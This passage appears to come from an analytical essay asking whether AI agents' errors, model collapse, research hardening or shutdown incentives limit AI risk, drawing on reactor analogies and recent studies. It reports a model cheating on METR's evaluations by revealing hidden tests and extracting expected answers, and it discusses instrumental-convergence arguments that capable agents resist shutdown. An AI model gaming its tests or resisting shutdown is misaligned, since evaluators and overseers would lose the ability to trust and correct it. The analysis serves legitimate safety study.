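An agent's average failure rate can fall over time even when its failure rate on each task is constant, so a falling curve does not show that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. For example, if half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours, the average failure rate starts at about 9 percent an hour. By hour 64, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the average is about 1 percent an hour. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the problem is general. The curves that researchers fit to METR's data, however precisely measured, cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task.

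If each task has a constant failure rate, the length at which two runs of the same task both succeed half the time should be half the one-run horizon, and for four runs it should be a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-run horizon was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter than the one-run horizon, so an agent's runs at the same task agree more often than a constant rate allows. Similarly, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

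Zhao's analysis of an earlier METR data release suggests that five leading models fail at a rising rate within a task, at least over part of it. If that held up, it would be the closest parallel to a reactor coefficient in the evidence on errors, since an agent would become more likely to fail the further it went. But the finding rests on several assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and in METR's newer release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The pattern may instead arise because human time is a loose guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, which makes a jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Zhao says researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to settle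 the question.

### The latest horizons

The 16-hour horizon in the example above is about as far as METR's scale goes. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A month later, METR (2026) reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and counted the model's attempts to cheat. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

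Agents' time horizons are much shorter on everyday work, which is less tidy than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence that errors still limit agents considerably in real research.

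The restraint is weakening there too. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. If a typical task in that range takes three hours, the half-life under Ord's original rule was about 1.4 hours in March and 2.7 hours in October. The true improvement may be larger, since researchers probably give their agents harder tasks as the agents get better.

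### Failing is not the same as stopping

An agent that has failed its task may well keep working. It can spend hours building on a mistaken assumption, with full access to its owner's files, and METR would count the run as a failure like any other. So even a high failure rate does little to limit an agent's activity.

An agent's failures give some protection against harms that require long, careful work, such as a months-long intrusion into a company's network, but less if the agent can keep trying. If each attempt at a 64-hour task has an independent 6 percent chance of success, twelve attempts have a slightly better than even chance of producing at least one success. METR's finding about GPT-5 complicates this calculation, because repetition may gain nothing on tasks the agent always fails, and errors offer no protection when it always succeeds. Many harms also take little work. Deleting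 a database can take a single command, which an agent with a 16-hour horizon will rarely get wrong.

### Errors that scatter

Even if agents keep acting, their mistakes might become too inconsistent for the agents to pursue a harmful goal for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same question at least 30 times, with different random choices each time, and split the error into bias, which is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance, which is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. They defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0 the model always makes the same mistake, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction.

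They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, real software bugs and questions about attitudes to AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

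Capability had a less consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models in the study, which had up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

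A model can have a larger share of its error from variance and still make fewer mistakes. Suppose a small model has an error of 40, half of it bias and half variance, while a larger one has an error of 10, made up of 3 bias and 7 variance. The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, at 70 percent against 50, but it has far less error of both kinds. Hägele and colleagues found that performance improved steadily with size, so their larger models were not wearing down, even where their errors became more scattered.

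Scatter is also fairly easy to reduce. The researchers collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. They note that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, since it usually cannot undo an attempt and try again, but they expect other forms of error correction to work similarly. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

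Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would change the kind of harm to expect, but accidents still do damage. The researchers qualify their conclusion by noting that their tasks had clear right answers, so training the models to answer correctly trained them towards the intended objective. If developers train a model towards the wrong objective, greater capability removes the inconsistency in its behaviour, and it pursues that objective consistently.

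Sinha and colleagues studied how errors build up within a run by giving models all the knowledge and the plan that a long task required, so that failures would come from carrying it out. The models became more likely to make a mistake when the text in front of them already contained their earlier mistakes. This positive feedback among errors would make useful work break down faster as a run went on. The effect also appeared in larger models, but reasoning before each answer reduced it and let models carry out much longer tasks in one go. Such reasoning is now standard in leading models because it makes them more useful, so developers have weakened this limit on long runs without needing to think of it as a limit.

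### Agents that wind down early

Reports about Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe the closest thing to a built-in tendency to stop. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run gradually fills it. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports that the model hurried to finish when it estimated that the window was nearly full. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even with plenty of room left, and its estimates of the remaining room were precise but too low. Engineers began to call this "context anxiety".

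In this case, the model's activity fills its context window, and the fuller window makes the model less likely to continue, without any outside decision. This has the general form of self-limiting feedback, although it was an accidental result of training rather than a designed safeguard.

Winding down was also easy to remove. Cognition switched on a context window of a million tokens but used only 200,000 of them, so the model behaved as if it had room to spare. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that the behaviour had largely gone by Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Sonnet 4.5. The behaviour was not especially safe either. A coding agent that rushes to finish may skip its tests, and one that runs out of room in the middle of a harmful task could pass its notes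 to a fresh copy to continue from.

### Training on a model's own output

Wear could also build up across generations of models. Developers collect training data from the internet, which now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so each generation learns partly from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new copy on the previous copy's output. Later generations produced more repetitive and less accurate text. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

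The main cause is that a finite sample tends to miss rare things. If a rare fact does not appear in the output of one generation, the next cannot learn it. A bell curve shows the same process in its simplest form. Draw n numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them by the standard method of maximum likelihood, draw n numbers from that, and repeat. On average the variance shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/n) each time:

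expected variance after m rounds = σ² · (1 − 1/n)^m

With 100 numbers per round, about 37 percent of the original variance remains after 100 rounds. The extremes disappear first, and the process cannot restore them.

Model collapse depends on discarding the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared training each round only on the latest output with training on that output plus all the earlier data. In a simple statistical model, the error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the data was replaced. When the data accumulated, the error never exceeded π²/6, or about 1.64, times its value after one round. Round i supplies only 1/i of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. Experiments with language models and image generators gave the same general result,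 and developers have no reason to delete their original data.

Papers published in 2025 disagree about how much danger remains. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues found in a mathematical model that even 1 percent of synthetic data can be enough to stop larger datasets from improving performance. "Collapse" here means that progress levels off, which is much milder than the decay Shumailov and colleagues described. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight conflicting definitions of the term and argued that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all the human data and train indiscriminately on the last model's output, which no developer does.

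Developers also select what they train on. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The check adds information that the model's output lacked. Reasoning models improved greatly this way, so training on a model's own output can increase capability as well as reduce it.

Collapse would be a poor safety mechanism even if it were common. It erodes rare knowledge first, and there is no reason to expect dangerous skills to disappear before useful ones. Developers would also notice the decline in ordinary tests and restore an earlier copy of the model, which would be as capable as before.

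### Pursuing a flawed score

Reinforcement learning can also damage a model when it trains the model to maximise a score that only approximates what people want. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the main model to score well with it. If this optimisation goes far enough, the main model produces answers that score highly even though people would not prefer them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They then trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised answers to score well with the smaller models.

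The score from the smaller model kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. The researchers described the true score in terms of d, the square root of a standard measure of how far the model's answers had moved from where they started. When they simply generated many answers and picked the one with the highest score, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β captures how quickly the flaws in the reward model begin to tell. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, they found that R(d) = d(α − β ln d) fitted better. Larger reward models and more training data softened the decline. Penalising the main model for moving too far from its starting point gave no better true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping the training early.

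The second term resembles a negative coefficient in that it grows with optimisation and eventually outweighs the first, but it reduces true quality, which the training process does not measure. Training responds to the measured score, which is still rising, so nothing slows the optimisation down. A developer who notices the decline can stop training, but then the limit comes from a person and not from the system itself. A developer who trusts the score will keep training the model to raise it while true quality falls.

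In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, a capable agent, sometimes cheated to get a better score. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR planned to use, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The model's time horizon depends heavily on whether such runs count as successes or failures. If METR scores them as failures, the model looks less capable, even though breaking into the test took skill and is closer to the behaviour a brake would need to prevent.

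## Does growing capability slow its own further growth?

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors, so each improvement can speed up the next. Each improvement also uses up a discovery, and the remaining discoveries tend to be harder to make. If research gets harder faster than AI gets better at helping with it, growing capability slows its own growth from one generation of models to the next, without anyone having to detect the growth or decide to limit it. This would be self-limiting feedback on the quantity that Yudkowsky compared to a reactor's multiplication factor. The damping effect of harder research very probably exists, but nobody has shown that it currently outweighs the boost from AI. Even where it does, capability keeps rising, but more slowly.

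### Gain against hardening

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reduces this contest to one equation:

dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

Here x is AI's capability at research, so dx/dt is the speed of progress. The constant r is the pace that people, money and computing power would set on their own. The factor f(x) is the productivity of research at capability x, which falls as the easier discoveries run out. The factor e^Φ is the boost from AI's help. It depends on how capable AI was a time τ earlier, because a discovery adds to that help only after a developer has tested it and trained a new model that uses it.

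The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a small rise in capability would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit went to waste. The transmitted fraction, χ, is the share of the benefit that gets through review, testing and training into the successor. Frontier hardening, σ, works against them. It is the rate at which research productivity falls as capability rises:

σ = −d(ln f)/dx

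Suppose a lucky discovery puts AI slightly ahead of where it would have been, by an amount ξ. If v is the current speed of progress, the harder problems at the new level slow progress by vσξ straight away. The extra help speeds it up by vχaξ, but only after the delay:

dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ)

The lead grows if χa is larger than σ and shrinks if it is smaller. Their ratio is the recursive reproduction number:

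R = χa / σ

Small gains compound if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In this model, the speed v multiplies both terms, so a developer who hires more people or buys more computers makes faster progress without changing R.

Suppose capability x runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the most that current methods could achieve. If the gain is 3, nothing is lost on the way (χ = 1), and hardening is 2/(1 − x), then R = 3(1 − x)/2, which starts at 1.5 and falls to 1 at x = 1/3. If we ignore the delay, the speed of progress is proportional to (1 − x)² · e^(3x).

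| Capability, x | Hardening, σ | R | Speed of progress (start = 1) | Speed without AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Progress speeds up for the first third of the way and then slows, gently at first. At the halfway point it is still faster than at the start. Even at x = 0.8, where R is only 0.3, AI's accumulated help makes progress eleven times as fast as it would otherwise be.

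Burtsev's own scenarios assume that half the benefit is lost at first and that the transmitted fraction rises with capability. With a gain of 3, R starts at 0.75, climbs to about 1.06 and drops below 1 again at about x = 0.3, so damping outweighs the boost at both ends of the range but not in between. Measuring R only at the start would not reveal this, much as tests near full power did not reveal the RBMK's instability.

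The delay controls how fast gains compound. If the lead grows exponentially at a rate λ, the equation for ξ becomes

λ + vσ = vχa · e^(−λτ)

When research is very fast, vσ dwarfs the λ beside it, and the equation reduces to e^(λτ) = R, or

λ ≈ ln R / τ

Each development cycle then multiplies the lead by R, and adding researchers cannot make the lead grow faster unless the cycle gets shorter. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the lead doubles about every ten months. Anything that lengthens the cycle, such as a mandatory wait between models, slows the compounding. Slow research also makes compounding much weaker. At the starting pace in Burtsev's scenarios, an R of 1.5 would double a lead only every 18 years, so AI development could pass the threshold long before anyone noticed.

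Gains can also compound across developers when each one's own reproduction number is below 1. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own AI and gets another 0.4 from the other's published papers, tools and departing staff. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so gains compound across the pair.

### Estimating the threshold from published data

Burtsev had no measurements of gain or hardening, and so chose values to show a range of outcomes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build a similar model and use published figures for its values where they can.

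They work with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher the less computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Past gains in efficiency affect the rate of new gains directly, because earlier discoveries make later ones easier or, more often, harder. They also act through AI, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1:

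E_direct + (E_research × E_capability) > 1

E_research measures how strongly new discoveries respond to AI capability, and E_capability measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Their product is the strength of the whole loop through AI.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. When efficiency doubles, its percentage growth falls if the rate of new gains less than doubles. If that rate more than doubles, percentage growth rises, even with the same people and computers. This condition contains Burtsev's ratio, because the loop through AI has to exceed 1 − E_direct. That term corresponds to frontier hardening, since it measures how quickly growth would slow without AI's help.

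Cunningham and colleagues set the return on research effort to 1 in their calibration because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had each been roughly tripling every year. Capability on Epoch AI's index rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in computing power (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale), and they assume that capability responds to algorithmic efficiency in the same way. Acceleration then sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

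Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold boost from AI, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, which would make the true average lower. But they also think each point adds a bigger boost than the last, so an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the latest one.

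The gap between 9 and 15 percent is also less certain than it looks. The 15 percent threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold. With that estimate, their formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, which 9 percent already exceeds. Other evidence points to a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort may be returning less than the calibration assumes.

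A separate calculation suggests that the threshold is further off. Older studies imply that one index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. On those figures, a developer would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI before a point was worth 15 percent. There is almost no public data on what share developers spend this way.

### A doubling at Anthropic

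The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to interview about fifteen employees and study benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

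Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

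METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI working on its own still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

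METR also looked for the kind of damping that Burtsev's model describes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says this finding covers the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and gave as its reason that the information could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word about bottlenecks.

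Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR's assessment is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Improving algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, roughly four- to ninefold.

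Cotra then allows for hardening. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and since the company can't hire people any faster, AI's contribution must keep growing to hold progress at its new speed. This brings the estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a boost of about twelvefold from internal models. Going from fourfold to twelvefold would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent threshold if it took fewer than about seven index points. Self-reports are a weak basis for that conclusion, especially as people may be judging the speed of their own tasks rather than the whole company's output.

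Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has passed the line in its own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's line for dramatic acceleration depends on the speed of progress and its cause, so a company can pass it while R is still below 1.

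### Why fast progress does not settle the question

The speed of progress is a poor guide to R. In the worked example, progress is faster at x = 0.5 than at x = 0, although R falls from 1.5 to 0.75. A developer could also double its speed by adding people and computers, even if R stayed below 1 throughout.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks more compute for experiments accounts for a large part of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both labour and compute doubles progress, but if compute stays fixed, labour has to rise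 3.5-fold to do the same. Counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to under half.

If this is right, the acceleration is less self-sustaining than it appears, because self-sustaining acceleration is defined with outside inputs held constant. But better AI also earns money, which buys more computers, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another loop and expect it to act more slowly than the one through research. The two loops together could sustain acceleration even if neither could alone.

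In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments still being updated in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation, which is that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. The speed-up that came with reasoning models in 2024 was mainly at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled. Each company's scores followed a fairly straight line before the change and a steeper one after it. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 change, because agents were not good enough then.

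On this reading, progress moved to a faster but steady pace. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the line on the index would keep curving upwards. About a year of noisy scores is too little to distinguish a continuing curve from a single change in slope. METR had evidence that nostalgebraist could not see, and its view that other factors helped start the acceleration is compatible with a boost from reinforcement learning. AI could have become the main cause afterwards, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that.

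In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from METR's assessment. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress will keep accelerating after that. The feedback loop has three stages, in which capability adds research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort adds capability. A modest rise in capability evidently produced a great deal of extra labour, so the first stage is stronger than Davidson had thought. This evidence is much less informative about the second stage, because a shortage of compute for experiments might begin to matter only later.

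### Where damping could come from

R falls if research gets harder, if less of AI's help reaches the next model, or if extra capability stops being useful for research. There are reasons to expect each of these.

The evidence that research gets harder is the strongest, because it covers many industries over long periods. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, which find that the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, measured as an elasticity, is well below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold improvement in technology only doubles the rate of new improvements, so percentage growth halves. These fields have kept growing steadily only by adding more and more researchers. Historical estimates for AI software are also below 1 when the boost from AI is left out. Cotra's calculation depends on the same effect, since AI's contribution has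 to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace.

Bottlenecks could limit how much AI speeds up its own development, even where good ideas remain. Suppose training a model takes 100 days, half of them spent on work that AI can speed up and half on work that it cannot. Doubling the speed of the first half cuts the total to 75 days, a gain of 33 percent in overall speed. The next doubling brings a gain of 20 percent and the one after that 11 percent. Training never takes less than 50 days, however fast AI becomes at its half. As AI gets better at the work it can do, each further improvement matters less, which weakens the feedback loop. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti wrote in 2026 of "endogenous dampening", and this kind of damping is endogenous in that the growth process itself produces it.

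Computing power is the most plausible bottleneck. By one estimate, OpenAI spent only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments, and thinking faster does not make an experiment run faster. Training compute could matter as much. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improved by 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones, so some discoveries seem to help only at large scale. If training runs stopped getting bigger, AI researchers might keep finding better algorithms without enough compute to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers knew training runs were growing, so they had little reason to look for methods that worked well on small ones. They might find such methods if compute stopped growing.

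Data is a third possible limit, since some researchers think most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better training data. Filtering text more carefully may give only a one-time gain. Reinforcement learning needs different data, mostly tasks whose answers a program can check, and AI may be able to produce those itself.

Human judgement may also become scarce. If AI produces more ideas than people can review, the fraction that gets reviewed falls as AI gets faster. This damping is easy to remove because developers can let AI do the reviewing, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

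The returns to intelligence may also saturate. Some problems have a best answer, and once a researcher is clever enough to find it, a cleverer one would not improve on it. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential, even the most intelligent researcher can make it at most twice as fast. Results may also depend on facts that only an experiment can reveal. If returns saturated, the recursive gain in Burtsev's terms would shrink, and R would fall even if the problems got no harder. How soon this would happen is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues say that researchers poorly understand both the returns to intelligence and the differences between human and AI researchers.

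Damping may also slow the wrong abilities. The loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a program can check, such as software and mathematics. These skills could keep improving quickly while progress in messier work stalled for lack of data. It is also fairly easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so hacking ability could continue to accelerate. If it did, a slowdown in AI's general usefulness would do little to reduce the danger.

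### A limit can be a high one

Certainty that damping will eventually slow AI's growth would not make AI safe, because the slowdown may come too late. Burtsev's scenarios illustrate this. They place broadly human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond that level, at x = 0.8. Without help from AI, human-level AI would arrive in 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys. The thresholds and gains are illustrative, so the differences between the rows matter more than the dates.

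| Recursive gain | Highest R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

All five rows follow the same hardening law and approach the same final limit, and hardening eventually brings R below 1 in each. In the last row, R falls below 1 only after AI has gone from human level to superintelligence in under six months. With a gain of 3, R never exceeds 1.06 and drops below 1 well before human level, yet superintelligence arrives 71 years sooner than it would without AI's help. Even a gain of 0.5, which keeps R far below 1 throughout, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

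A new kind of model or training method could also raise the limit, since Burtsev's x = 1 is the most that current methods could achieve. In the worked example, R has fallen to 1 by x = 1/3. If a breakthrough then moved the limit from 1 to 1.5, hardening would drop from 3 to about 1.7 and R would rise to 1.75. Progress could come in several such bursts, each ending as a set of methods reached its limit. Capable AI might itself find the next breakthrough.

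It is hard to say how much room current methods have left. Improvements to a program that already runs at half its possible speed will soon stop, but the 700-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency since 2019 shows that other limits have been far away. A limit may also be too high to prevent harm, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a bullet, which has a top speed but still pierces skin. Damping offers protection only if it takes hold below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and no one can show that with the available models.

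Hardening still meets the tests drawn from reactor law better than most candidates. It arises from the research itself, without a sensor, and nobody can simply switch it off. It also acts at once, while AI's boost comes only with the next model. But hardening has to outweigh that boost across the whole range of capability, including levels no one has reached, and the evidence from Anthropic gives little reason to assume that it does so even now.

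### Slower growth is still growth

AI development differs from a reactor in what dies away below the threshold. Neutrons last only a fraction of a second, so their number falls as soon as the chain reaction stops fully replacing them. Developers, however, keep the algorithms they have found and the models they have trained, and hardening takes none of them away. When R is below 1, only the lead from a lucky discovery fades, because AI would eventually have reached the same level without the luck. By then, capability is higher than when the lead began.

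A reactor's power therefore corresponds to the speed of AI progress, and capability corresponds to the total heat the reactor has produced. AI progress stops speeding up at R = 1, which corresponds to the reactor's power levelling off. In the worked example, this happens at x = 1/3, where capability is rising fastest. Progress slows after that, but it stops only at the limit of current methods.

If a reactor's power climbs too high, an operator can lower it by inserting the control rods, but hardening does not reduce the capability an AI model already has. A model that can do serious harm keeps that ability however slowly its successors improve, and people would have to restrict or delete it to remove the danger.

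## Does a more capable agent have more reason to stop, or less?

People can restrict or delete a dangerous model only if the model does not prevent them. For this to get easier over time, agents would need more reason to accept shutdown as they became more capable. The best-known argument on the subject suggests the opposite, because an agent with almost any goal has some reason to keep running, and a capable one can do more to avoid shutdown. The argument has large gaps as a prediction of catastrophe, but it does show that capability alone does not make agents accept shutdown. Capability mostly magnifies the effect of whatever preference about shutdown an agent already has.

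### You can't fetch the coffee

Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the argument its usual form. Some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation or gathering resources, would help with a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those aims. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that acts as if it wants the coffee fetched can have reason to resist its off switch even if it doesn't fear death.

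Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite set of states, each with a reward, and follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. They took a reward function, shuffled its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counted how many of the shuffled versions favoured each action.

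In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli use the video game Pac-Man to illustrate how often survival leads to the best outcome. Suppose a game can end with a ghost killing the player, or with the player surviving to reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to those endings, and death is the best ending in only two of them. With 999 ways to survive and a different value for each ending, death would be best in only one assignment in a thousand.

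Turner and colleagues also gave "power" a formal meaning, which is how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the best policy would collect from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get that state's reward. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, and with n places the power is n/(n + 1).

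These results assume that the agent sees its whole environment and acts optimally, and the main result on shutdown covers only agents that care solely about their average reward over an endless future. "Most" reward functions means most of the shuffled versions, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues point out that trained agents are rarely optimal and that developers try to choose good rewards, so the shuffled versions are not equally likely in practice. They conjecture but do not prove that agents avoiding shutdown would also gather resources at other agents' expense. Even in their model, they describe a small environment in which the move that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

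Turner later became much more critical of this work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post on the result, calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. Rewards shape an agent's behaviour, but the trained agent need not be trying to maximise them.

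The 2022 sequel drops the assumption of optimality and bears more directly on capability. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward used in training, can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting under which the agent accepts shutdown has n distinct counterparts under which it survives, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to shutdown.

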